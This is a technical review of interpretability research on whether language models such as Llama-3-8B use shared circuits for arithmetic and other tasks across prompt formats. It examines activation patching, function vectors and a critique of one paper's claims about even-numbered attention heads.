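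The knockout result is stronger evidence for the shared-circuit hypothesis, because removing one set of neurons hurt all three formats. Separate work on a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, also supports the hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined how that model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds the numbers (6 + 8 = 14) and then converts the sum into a month (February). It reused the same 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, across all the tasks studied. These tasks differ in more than format, so the reuse is, if anything, more surprising than reuse between an equation and a line of Python.

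### Whether the neurons play the same role

Naganna and colleagues checked whether the shared neurons, which matter in every format, also do the same thing in each. For each format separately, they sorted the neurons into families by the pattern each neuron responds to or promotes, such as "range of the result" or "remainder of an operand". One neuron can belong to several families. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 30.6% of the neurons across the four operations had exactly the same classification in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication.

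Partial agreement was higher, with an average score of 0.64. Each neuron's score was the number of families it had in all three formats divided by the number it had in at least one. A neuron classed under range and remainder in equations and code, but only under range in word problems, would score 0.5.

Some agreement would arise by chance, because a few families are very common. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the classifications among neurons, exact matches for multiplication fell from 20.1% to 2.4%. The average overlap between two formats fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.57.

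Shuffling does not remove another source of agreement. The families that concern the result depend partly on which tokens a neuron's output vector promotes, and that vector does not change with the format. A neuron that promotes numbers ending in 5 does so whether the prompt is code or prose. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a common role than the comparison with shuffled labels suggests. The exact match rate for multiplication is also low enough that many neurons could respond to different things in different formats.

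### The transfer experiment

All of this concerns problems that the model solves. To study failures, Naganna and colleagues looked for problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and used up to 600 of them for each direction of transfer. They patched the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failing one. The recovery rates they give for Llama-3-8B are all for failed equations:

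| Operation | Donor: code | Donor: word problem |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | above 97% | above 97% |
| Subtraction | above 97% | above 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | variable, lower with more neurons | about 90% |

The rates for addition and subtraction were measured with lists of about 50 neurons per layer. The patch includes only neurons on all three lists, so it changes the activations of at most 800 of the roughly 229,000 MLP neurons in layers 16 to 31. Patching the same number of random neurons rescued almost nothing.

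Llama-3-8B got between 543 and 621 multiplication problems right in code but wrong as equations. Naganna and colleagues tested at most 600 of them, so a recovery rate of 80 to 85% amounts to roughly 430 to 510 corrected answers, a large effect for so few neurons.

Division from code is the exception, with recovery falling as the lists grew. Naganna and colleagues attribute this to neurons with code-specific activation patterns that interfere with the equation run. If they are right, the values of some neurons that rank high in all three formats are not simply interchangeable between formats, which limits the shared-circuit hypothesis even within the late MLPs.

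The reported rates do not cover word problems as a target format, although Llama-3-8B performed worst on multiplication in that format. Naganna and colleagues say that transfer substantially improved accuracy in the two smaller models, but they do not give rates in the text.

### How many additions failed

The highest recovery rates are for addition, where there are few failures to recover. Naganna and colleagues report at least 20,000 correct additions in each format, but not how many they tried or how many failed.

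In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 100, using slightly different prompts. The model solved 96.2% of additions as equations, 99.8% as word problems and 99.9% as Python. As a rough guide, these figures suggest that about 3.7% of additions succeed in code but fail as equations. The gap was wider for subtraction (89.9% against 100%).

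A failure rate of 3.8% in a pool with 20,000 correct answers would mean about 800 failures, enough to fill the quota of 600. The experiment may have been as large for addition as for multiplication, but this can't be confirmed from the published counts. Either way, "above 97%" applies only to the small minority of additions that the model gets wrong in a format it has nearly mastered. Many of these may be near misses, where the right answer is already a close second and needs only a little extra support.

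It would also help to know what the model answered instead, but Naganna and colleagues do not break the failures down this way. A base model given a bare equation may get the sum wrong, or it may continue with something other than a number. In the second case, a patch that only made the model produce a number would count as a rescue if the correct sum was already the most likely number.

### Whether the patch carries the answer

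The formula for the indirect effect is a specific reason to suspect answer injection. Its first term measures how much copying a neuron from another run raises the probability of *that run's answer*. In the example above, this term contributed five-sixths of the score. It will often dominate because *r*′ starts with a very low probability, and even a small absolute increase can be large relative to it. Naganna and colleagues thus selected neurons largely for their ability to import a donor's answer, then found that copying them from a donor with the correct answer made the model give that answer. Randomly chosen neurons were not selected this way, so their failure to rescue the model is to be expected.

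A neuron could raise *r*′ by carrying an operand that later layers use, in which case the patch would not contain the answer. The classification of the shared neurons makes this less likely as a general explanation. In the equation format, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels (79%) that Naganna and colleagues gave to Llama-3-8B's addition neurons describe the result, and the rest describe the operands. The share is 81% in code and 75% in word problems. These are shares of labels rather than neurons, since a neuron can have several labels, but they suggest that the patch mostly carries information about the sum. In Llama-3.2-1B, only 56% of the labels in the equation format describe the result, so a transfer experiment on that model may transfer more information about the operands.

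The patch also acts late. As the previous section described, a probe can read more than half of the answers from layer 19, and its accuracy peaks at layer 29, reaching 92% for equations and 97% for code. Because the experiment replaced neurons in all layers from 16 to 31, we cannot tell from the recovery rate whether layers 16 to 18 contributed anything. Patching only those three layers would be a simple test.

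According to Shan, Naganna and colleagues planned a control with mismatched donors, which use the same operator with different operands. But they give no recovery rate for it in their results or appendices, and the captions of their transfer figures mention only matched donors and random neurons.

The missing number matters because "activation state" could mean either a general condition, such as being ready to add, or a state specific to the problem. A run on 20+41 could supply a general condition just as well as a run on 28+47, so a high recovery rate with mismatched donors would support that reading. If the state is instead specific to the problem, as in the toy example, where the right state for 28+47 is the one that promotes 75, mismatched donors would fail, as they would under answer injection.

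### Where the formats may part ways earlier

Even if no rescue involved injection, the wrong activations would still need a cause. A neuron's activation is σ(x · kᵢ), and the pattern kᵢ is the same in every run. If a neuron's activation differs between the code and equation runs, the incoming vector x must differ too. Layer 16 is the first layer Naganna and colleagues patched, and x there comes entirely from attention heads and earlier MLPs, which they did not patch. So the difference between the formats begins outside the neurons they tested. It could be a slightly worse representation of one operand, or a separate early circuit that feeds the same late neurons.

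Naganna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the attention heads that bring the operands to the final token, and leave this to future work. Mamidanna and colleagues had studied this routing in the same model and found that it differs between formats.

They removed as much communication between tokens as they could while the model still solved equations. In the first 15 layers (0 to 14), they replaced each token's state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but other numbers elsewhere. The state at "47" in "28+47=" then still encodes that 47 is being added to another number, but not that the other number is 28. In layers 15 and 16, the last token could read from all the others, but they could not read from one another. From layer 17 on, the last token could no longer read from the others.

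This pared-down model solved 85% of the two-number additions that the full model solved as equations, and 99% of the subtractions. It solved 100% of additions in simple wording such as "The sum of 28 and 47 is". On word problems about cookies, it solved 0.5% of additions and 2% of subtractions, and on Python, 0.1% and 2%. The full model solved at least 99.4% of the problems in both of these formats. Word problems and Python therefore need more than the equation route, and they are the two formats that Naganna and colleagues used as donors.

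Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that stories and programs require additional components to understand the text. The Python prompts assign the numbers to the variables *a* and *b* before adding them. The experiment blocked communication in the early layers, where the model may have to connect each variable with its value. The explanation is less obvious for the word problems. The averages come from prompts that share the same wording, so they should still contain the information that the story calls for addition. The missing information probably concerned the particular numbers.

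This evidence shows that the overlap among late neurons cannot be assumed to hold for the whole computation, but it does not prove that the routes are entirely different. Code might use the same heads in layers 15 and 16 as equations do, after some extra preparation.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced the order in which a model processes word problems. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the operation reaches the last token around layers 13 and 14, and the operands around layers 15 and 16. The MLPs then begin to calculate at layer 18.

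They confirmed this order by replacing the layer's entire output at the last token. In one experiment, the donor problem amounted to 5+3 and the target to 11−7. Patching at layer 14 made 18 (11+7) more likely, so the target run had applied the donor's operation to its own numbers. From layer 15 this effect faded and the donor's answer, 8, became more likely, and by layer 18 the patch produced 8. In another experiment, the donor problem contained only letters and called for *x* − *y*. Patching its output into a problem that amounted to 5+3 shifted the answer towards 2. Neither 18 nor 2 was the answer to the donor problem, so the patches that favoured them cannot have worked by answer injection.

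Put together, the studies give a rough timetable for the last token in the Llama-3 models with eight billion parameters:

| Layers | Event | Formats tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | The operation arrives | Word problems | Cheng and colleagues |
| 15–16 | The operands arrive | Equations, word problems | Mamidanna and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| 18 | MLPs begin to calculate | Word problems | Cheng and colleagues |
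| 19 | A probe reads over half of the answers | All three | Naganna and colleagues |
| About 24 | The answer is among the top tokens when the state is converted directly to logits | Equations | Mamidanna and colleagues |

The first neurons that Naganna and colleagues patched are in the MLP of layer 16. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so the operation and both operands have normally arrived by the time these neurons act. The patch could therefore correct the result of a failure at any of these earlier steps without showing which one failed. Cheng and colleagues' experiment at layer 18 illustrates this risk, although they replaced the whole state and Naganna and colleagues replaced only selected neurons.

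The accuracy figures also suggest that the failures on equations start before the late neurons. Llama-3-8B gets 96.9% of products right in code, so its late neurons can produce almost all of these answers when they receive the right input. It gets only 75.4% of the same products right as equations. If the same neurons do the multiplying in both formats, they must receive worse input from equations. One possible cause is the sparse route that Mamidanna and colleagues found for equations, though they found it mainly on addition and subtraction. The route was less complete for multiplication, where it preserved 71% of the full model's correct answers.

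To test whether the failures come from the attention heads' output at the last token in layers 15 and 16, one could patch that output from code runs into failed equation runs. If this rescued the equations, it would implicate those heads' output, and the equation run's own MLPs would have done the multiplying. Patching from code prompts with different operands would add to the evidence, since the answer should then match the code prompt's operands.

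A failed patch would be harder to interpret. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that, after the operands have arrived, the directions that encode a digit depend on the next higher digit. Copying a digit's direction between contexts with different higher digits failed to change the answer as intended, but it worked after a learned rotation was applied to the direction. If code and equations encode operands in rotated versions of the same directions, a plain patch between them could fail even if they share the computation.

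## Moving an operation between numbers and letters

Naganna and colleagues copied a donor's activations unchanged, so the copy could include anything the donor run had computed, even the answer. Researchers can instead run the donor problem twice, with two different operations, and transfer only the difference between the two sets of activations. Much of what the runs share, such as the notation, cancels out. Shan tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moving operations between numbers, letters and binary strings.

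### The difference between two operations

Shan's three domains are the numbers 0 to 15, the letters "a" to "p", and the binary strings 0000 to 1111. Items correspond by position, so "a" matches 0 and "p" matches 15. The three operations are successor, which gives the next item; predecessor, which gives the previous one; and reflection, which turns *x* into 15 − *x*. Successor and predecessor wrap around at the ends.

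Suppose the model has to give the successor of "i", which is "j". To move it towards the predecessor, "h", Shan ran the model on the number 3 with each operation and subtracted one residual vector from the other:

Δ(3) = s(predecessor, 3) − s(successor, 3)

Here *s* is the residual vector at the last position before the model answers. Shan then added the difference to the same position in the letter run:

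s′(successor, "i") = s(successor, "i") + Δ(3)

If Δ(3) carries the change of operation in a form that also works for letters, "h" should become more likely relative to "j". In general, for a change from operation A to operation B,

Δ(x) = s_source(B, x) − s_source(A, x)

s′_target(A, π(x)) = s_target(A, π(x)) + Δ(x), with π(x) = (x + 5) mod 16.

Unlike a steering vector, Δ is not an average. Shan computed it separately for each of the 16 items.

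The function π pairs each item with one five places further on, so the number 3 goes with "i" (position 8) rather than "d" (position 3). If 3 were paired with "d", the two predecessors would be 2 and "c", which is in position 2. A difference that carried only "position 2" would then produce the right letter and look like a transferred operation. With the shift, the same difference would favour "c", but the correct answer is "h".

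This does not rule out every way of transferring an answer. Suppose the model represents both numbers and letters in order along a line. Δ(3) might then contain a step from one donor answer, 4, to the other, 2. Adding this to a run that had already begun to form "j" would move the answer two places back, to "h", without the model ever applying a different operation. Reflection would be a better test because the step between the answers depends on the item. Changing successor to reflection moves the answer forward from 4 to 12 for the number 3, but back from "j" to "h" for the letter "i".

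Such a step between answers is less likely because Shan patched layers 20 and 21, just before the answer onset, though a weaker form of the answer may already be present there.

### How much of the effect depends on the operation

Shan measured the log-probability of "h" minus that of "j", and scaled the change so that 0 is the untouched successor run and 1 is a letter run with an actual predecessor prompt. The three controls, measured on the same scale, were the difference for a wrong pair of operations, 32 random vectors with the same norm as the real difference, and four patches that should change nothing. The values below for the first two controls are calculated from the gaps Shan reports between them and the real difference.

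| Added to the target run | Numbers to letters | Letters to numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct difference | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Wrong pair of operations | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Random vectors (average) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Patches that change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random vectors have almost no effect, but the wrong pair of operations produces about half the effect. This may be because two differences can share a component. For example, changing successor to reflection also removes successor, which alone could make "j" less likely. Only the remaining 0.27 depends on using the right pair, and the corresponding figure for letters to numbers is 0.16.

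If the model is equally confident in both tasks, "h" and "j" are equally likely at a recovery of 0.5, so an average of 0.55 is only slightly past the point where the answer would change. Shan's effect measures compare only these two letters, so they wouldn't show whether "c" had also become more likely.

These figures come from the only candidate that passed all of Shan's tests. Shan chose 36 candidates in advance, combining two prompt wordings, three pairs of domains and six ordered changes of operation, and recorded them privately. Each candidate had to pass on two separate splits of the data. The one that passed changed successor to predecessor between numbers and letters, using the prompt wording that spelled out the whole procedure. Its p-value, corrected for the 36 candidates, was about 0.007.

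The rate of one success in 36 understates the result because it includes candidates that were never tested. Shan tested a candidate only if the model could already do both operations in both domains, with at least 14 of 16 answers correct for each. Twelve candidates qualified on the first split and five of them passed. Six qualified on the second and three passed. Four candidates that involved reflection, which is a better test of whether an operation transfers, passed on one split, but none passed on both, so that question remains open. The opposite change, from predecessor to successor in the same wording, also failed on the second split.

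Shan then retested the successful candidate with a different software library and got identical effect sizes. This makes an error in the patching code less likely but adds no new evidence about the model. Both splits also covered the same 16 items, so the second did not test the method on new numbers or letters.

Shan's experiment shifts a working run to another operation and does not rescue a failed one. Without the patch, the model would have correctly answered "j" to the letter prompt, and the patch moves it towards an answer that is wrong for that prompt. The experiment includes no format-specific failure, so it has no recovery rate. It suggests that, for one pair of operations in one model, something computed from numbers can change what the model does with letters. That would help a failing run only if the model had failed by choosing the wrong operation.

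### Vectors that encode a task

Researchers have studied a coarser kind of transfer, using function vectors, much more widely. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without worked examples in the prompt. To build one, researchers run the model on many prompts with worked examples and average each attention head's output at the last token. They then sum the averages for the few heads with the largest causal effect on the answer.

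If a model used a single representation of "antonym" in every format, function vectors from different formats should be similar and interchangeable. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

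The function vectors for one relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of format. The format thus shaped the vectors more than the task did. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word, so the use of letters as multiple-choice answers does not alone explain the grouping.

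Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads. They chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format. The top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap in any of the four models. In the large Llama, the top 50 had one head in common.

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors by adding them to ambiguous prompts, which contained three examples of antonyms followed by two of English–French translation. For "salty", the large Llama favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which output each antonym vector promoted most, with the increase in percentage points.

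| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French function vector transferred the task but also made the model answer in French. The multiple-choice vector transferred mostly the punctuation of its prompts, in which the answers are letters in brackets. If researchers had scored only whether the model answered "sweet", both vectors would have counted as failures, even though the French one did produce an antonym.

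The concept vectors did better here, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt but seem unable to start one. They also generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. A representation that stays the same across formats may therefore not be the one that produces the answer, so finding one with a probe or a similarity measure does not show that the formats share a circuit.

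### The same heads with different outputs

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that mattered in all three formats, and found three in the large Llama that were among the ten most important for each. Even in these heads, the outputs for one relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. A head can therefore belong to the circuits for both formats without producing interchangeable outputs, which is a reason to interpret any overlap between lists of components cautiously.

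But low similarity doesn't prove that the values are incompatible. In another experiment, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the worked examples in a prompt, so that they no longer illustrated the relation, and replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts in another format. They report the increase in the probability of the correct answer for the most effective head:

| Format of the intact prompts | Scrambled prompt | Increase in probability |
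|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, French | Open-ended, English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended, English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended, English | Open-ended, French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended, French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Multiple-choice activations thus helped with open-ended questions, although the function vector built from multiple-choice prompts had mainly promoted a bracket. The two interventions differ in strength. The patch replaced one head's output with an average of ordinary outputs, while the steering experiment added the outputs of five heads at ten times their natural size. At that size, the vector's punctuation component may have overwhelmed its antonym component.

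Transfer in the opposite direction, from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, almost completely failed. Answering a multiple-choice prompt may require something that open-ended prompts don't provide, such as a way to match a word to its letter. Alternatively, no single head may have much influence on multiple-choice answers, in which case a patch from another multiple-choice prompt would do little better. Choosing between these explanations requires measuring the effect of that same-format patch as a baseline.

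In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built one set of function vectors from examples such as "Japan" followed by "Tokyo", and another from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The two sets shared only 7 of their 20 most important attention heads in models with three billion parameters, and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

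Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as one would expect if they carried different information. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering. Heads chosen for their effect on instructions were fairly useful for building vectors from examples, but heads chosen for their effect on examples were less useful for building vectors from instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two ways of prompting use different, partly overlapping mechanisms, but add that their methods could have missed a common representation.

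### Transfer between templates

Function vectors transfer much better between wordings that ask for the same kind of answer. Nadaf, whose vectors for antonyms, plurals and past tenses appeared earlier as an example of averaging, tested 12 tasks on six models. Each task had eight templates, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs of templates in all. Unlike the vectors above, Nadaf's do not depend on a choice of heads. The results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B include the model's accuracy on bare prompts and on prompts with five examples:

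| Task | Bare prompt | Vector from same template | Vector from another template | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Capital city | 8% | 67% | 63% | 84% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 36% | 37% | 49% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83% | 66% | 86% |
| Plural | 45% | 85% | 89% | 88% |

Unlike Shan's experiment, Nadaf's repairs failures. The model named 84% of the capitals after five examples but only 8% from a bare prompt, so most of its errors were format-specific. A vector from another template raised accuracy to 63%, correcting roughly 60% of the failures or more. Answer injection does not explain the gain, because the vector is an average. As noted earlier, though, Nadaf's figures are somewhat generous.

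The model probably already had a method for recalling capitals, too, before the vector was added. Accuracy on bare prompts correlated strongly with accuracy after steering (0.72 to 0.87 across the six models), and Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. For example, a base model may continue "The capital of France is" with a description of the city, and the vector may only make it give the name immediately.

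Nadaf's templates came in four styles, such as questions and code-like expressions. Vectors transferred as well between styles as within them. In the base Llama, average accuracy was 42% within a style and 44% between styles, and none of the six models showed a significant difference. The formats are not comparable to those of Opiełka and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with these. All of Nadaf's templates name or describe the task and require a short answer directly after the prompt. None requires the model to select a letter or reply in the language of the examples.

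### When a vector steers in only one format

A vector that works in one format and fails in another may be a poor vector. In Nadaf's data, a vector's accuracy on its own template strongly predicted its accuracy on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Vector quality varied widely between templates. In the base Llama, the plural vector from "{X} in plural form is" reached only 16% on its own template, while six of the other seven plural vectors reached 100% on theirs. Researchers should therefore check how well a vector works in the format it came from before blaming the target format.

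Comparing the vectors' directions is a poor substitute for this check. After Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer. Nearly orthogonal vectors, like those Opiełka and colleagues found, could still have the same effect.

A vector that works in one format may fail in another because it carries over too much of the original format, as with the bracket. Its strength may also be wrong for the new format, or the model may represent the task along a different direction there. In all three cases, the two formats could still share every later step. Failure would be better evidence for distinct circuits if a vector built in the target format worked at the same layer and the imported one failed at several strengths. Even then, the evidence would be about how the model represents the task, not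 the computation that follows.

Success is similarly limited as evidence. When a vector for "antonym" works in a new template, this shows that the target run can use the other format's signal about which task to perform. The target run still has to find the antonym, and it could do so with its own components.

Shan's subtraction suggests a way to test whether the format prevents a vector from transferring. Multiple-choice function vectors for different relations have an average similarity of about 0.90, so most of each vector is shared. If two vectors with that similarity have equal length, their difference is about 45% as long as either one. Subtracting the average multiple-choice vector from the antonym vector should therefore remove much of what promotes the bracket. If the remainder made "sweet" more likely, that would indicate that multiple-choice prompts do produce a usable representation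 of the task, and that the original vector failed because it also carried the format.

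## Comparing 9.8 with 9.11 in different prompt templates

Nadaf's templates affected how readily a model carried out a task. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) describes a case where the template determines whether a model gets one question right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 in two templates and answered correctly in a third. Sandoval corrected the answer by patching the attention output of a single layer, and concluded that the templates share a circuit. The evidence is weak because it comes almost entirely from one question and some of the reported results contradict others. Sandoval posted the paper in August 2025, and no revised version, replication or published critique seems to have followed.

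### One question in three templates

The question was always "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?"

| Template | What surrounds the question | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Answer:" after it | 0% |
| Question and answer (Q&A) | "Q:" before it, "A:" on the next line | 100% |
| Chat | Meta's markers for the user's and the assistant's turns | 95% |

Sandoval ran each template 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, the same prompt then gives the same answer every time, so 1,000 runs contain little more information than one. Sandoval's confidence interval for the repair, 99.7% to 100%, treats the runs as independent trials, and it doesn't measure how often the patch would work on other questions.

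Sandoval's 95% error rate for the chat template is hard to reconcile with temperature 0, at which the model should fail either always or never, and Sandoval elsewhere gives 100% for the same template. Several error rates for other models, such as 25% for Mistral-7B, are also hard to reconcile with the ten runs Sandoval reports for each, since they are not multiples of 10%.

Some of the experiments may also have compared different prompts from the ones in the table. In the main text, the template with "Q:" and "A:" around the question always fails, but an appendix shows it as the prompt that Sandoval describes as reliably correct. A later list of exact templates agrees with the main text.

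Sandoval tried the simple and Q&A templates on five pairs of numbers:

| Numbers | Simple | Q&A | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8, 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 10.9, 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |
| 8.7, 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85, 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4, 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |

Sandoval counts this as success on four pairs out of five, but only two pairs showed the error, and the patch fixed one of them. The other, 10.9 and 10.11, is not good evidence against the patch because the model's answer was unclear even in the simple template, so there was no successful run to copy from. The recovery rate for format-specific failures is therefore one out of one.

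The three pairs without an error suggest that something about 9.11 itself may be involved. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes mistakes of this kind to tokenization. "9.11" often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares 11 with the single digit at the end of the other number. This would also make 8.12 bigger than 8.7, but Llama got that pair right in the failing template. The developers of Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons, found that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses fired when the model compared 9.8 with 9.11. According to Sandoval, steering these neurons downwards reduced the error rate by 21%. A patch might correct the answer by weakening such associations, without changing how the model compares decimals.

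### Steering eight neurons, and patching whole layers

Before the successful patch, Sandoval tried steering eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that seemed more active in the chat template. The steering vector was their activation in the simple template minus their activation in the chat template. Adding it at strengths up to 10 never made the answer correct. Sandoval interprets this as strong evidence of "irremediable entanglement", meaning that the neurons that cause the error are also necessary for a correct comparison.

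However, the steering vector was close to zero. Sandoval calls only one of its eight entries meaningful, and that entry was 0.064. Another was 0.113, for a neuron with an activation of about 1.7. Even at strength 10, steering would change these two neurons' activations by only 0.64 and 1.13. The eight neurons, out of roughly 130,000 in those layers, behaved almost identically in both templates. The simplest explanation is that they have little to do with the difference between the templates. A steering vector computed from the whole residual stream might still have worked.

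Sandoval also copied whole layers from the simple run into the Q&A run. The model then wrote strings such as "://://php", whether the patch was in the early or the late layers. Sandoval concludes that the two templates use incompatible representations.

Misalignment could have caused the same gibberish. The prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval patched them position by position from the start until the shorter one ended. The "Q:" at the beginning of the failing prompt shifts everything after it by two places. If each word, number and punctuation mark is one token, the patch matches the prompts like this:

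| Position | Simple run (donor) | Q&A run (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "9" of 9.8 | "bigger" |
| 7 | "8" | "9" of 9.8 |
| 9 | "9" of 9.11 | "8" |
| 11 | "11" | "9" of 9.11 |
| 13 | "Answer" | "11" |
| 15–16 | Nothing | "A:" |

The real tokenization has a few more tokens, but the shift is the same. Replacing the residual stream at these positions would scramble the question, and the output could break down even if the two templates represented every word identically. One could test this by shifting activations from the Q&A run by two positions and patching them back into the same run. If the model still produced gibberish, the shift alone would be enough to explain it.

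### The patch at layer 10

Sandoval then replaced only the output of the attention heads and let the MLP in the same layer compute from the new values. At layers 6 to 9, the answer stayed wrong or became ambiguous, and at layers 11 to 28 it stayed wrong. At layer 10, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 runs. The reverse patch, from the Q&A run into the simple run, made the model answer 9.11 every time.

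If these results hold, the later layers of the Q&A run can produce the right answer when the attention output at layer 10 changes. This fits the shared-circuit hypothesis for those layers. The reverse patch is evidence that the successful run also depends on this output.

But the patch at layer 10 was misaligned in the same way as the patches that produced gibberish. It probably replaced the target's values for "11" with the donor's values for "Answer", which could have corrected the answer simply by interfering with the model's representation of 9.11. The question has only two sensible answers, so a disturbance that changes the answer without destroying the output will often produce the other one. This also applies to the reverse patch.

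Sandoval also searched more than twenty layers and several kinds of component using the same question, and didn't confirm the choice of layer 10 on new failures. The control experiments with random neurons and an unrelated prompt tested the eight neurons, not this patch. The best available control compares heads at layer 10, where patching all sixteen even-numbered heads worked but patching all sixteen odd-numbered heads never did. If the experiments on heads are sound, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the success.

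It is unclear whether Sandoval patched attention outputs or attention weights. The main text describes the attention output, but the specifications at the end of the paper describe attention weights, the proportions in which each head draws on the various positions. The difference matters for answer injection because an attention output contains information from the donor run and could include part of an answer. Patched weights change only how much each head draws on each position, and the information at those positions comes from the target run. They could still favour 9.8 by directing attention towards it.

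### Even-numbered heads and the threshold of eight

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered from 0. Sandoval reports that patching any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads always corrects the answer, that patching seven or fewer never does, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads works. Sandoval concludes that even heads specialise in comparing numbers.

These claims conflict with others in the same paper. In the introduction, Sandoval writes that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success. One figure reports a 100% success rate for every even head patched alone, while a table reports 0% for single heads.

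The numbering of heads also has no role in the computation, because the heads of a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their contributions. If 16 of the 32 heads mattered for this question, they would all be even-numbered by chance in only about one in 600 million cases, which is less likely than an error in the experiment.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes one error that could be involved. An attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side and multiplies them by the output projection, a matrix that mixes them. Cutting the result into equal slices does not isolate individual heads, because each slice contains contributions from all of them. Huang found this mistake in existing code for removing heads. In GPT-2 small, the measured effects of the slices were almost uncorrelated with those of the real heads (r = 0.057), and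 the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

Sandoval does not state where the code separates the heads. If the code cuts the mixed output, each slice contains something from every head, which makes it less surprising that any eight slices would be enough. But the odd slices should then work about as well as the even ones, so Huang's error could explain only part of the pattern.

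A gradual change in the logits could produce the sharp threshold. Suppose 9.11 leads by 1.9 logits and each patched head reduces the lead by 0.25. Patching seven heads reduces it by 1.75, and the model still answers 9.11. Patching eight reduces it by 2, and the model answers 9.8. At temperature 0, the success rate then jumps from 0% to 100%, although the eighth head had no more effect than the others. Sandoval found a similar jump when at least 60% of the attention pattern was replaced, which could have the same cause. Measuring log-probabilities, as Huang recommends, would show whether the change was gradual.

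Sandoval offers a different explanation, which a count of the possible sets of heads rules out. It is based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Sandoval claims that a correct comparison requires five features and that each even head contributes to two or three of them, so any eight even heads supply all five, while seven are only guaranteed to supply four. But if every set of eight supplies a given feature, at most seven of the sixteen even heads can lack it, so a set of seven misses that feature only if it consists of exactly those heads. With five features, at most five sets of seven can fail, whereas Sandoval says all 11,440 should.

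Sandoval probably tested only a small sample of these combinations. Fifty runs for every possible set of even heads and of odd heads would total about 6.6 million. The paper gives four to five hours as the total computing time, which would require more than 360 runs per second if they were done one at a time.

*Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, adds that the repair improved accuracy by 60% without affecting overall performance. The paper contains neither result. The 60% seems to come from the share of the attention pattern that the patch had to replace.

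### When a patch is too large or too small

Sandoval concludes more generally that a rescue may fail because the patch is the wrong size. Patching the whole attention output of layer 10 succeeded, but patching the entire layer, its MLP alone, or a single head failed. The data are weak, but the idea is reasonable, because patching the whole residual stream at every position overwrites the question in the target prompt, and patching one head may change too little to affect the answer.

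Work on other errors supports the second point. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines models that get the sign of a mathematical result wrong. On 147 determinant problems, the wrong sign's logit was on average 5.19 higher than the correct sign's. The most influential attention head had less than 7% of the effect of the MLPs combined, and intervening on it corrected none of the errors. A study that patched one head at a time would have rescued none of these problems, even if all the heads belonged to a circuit that the model also uses for problems it solves.

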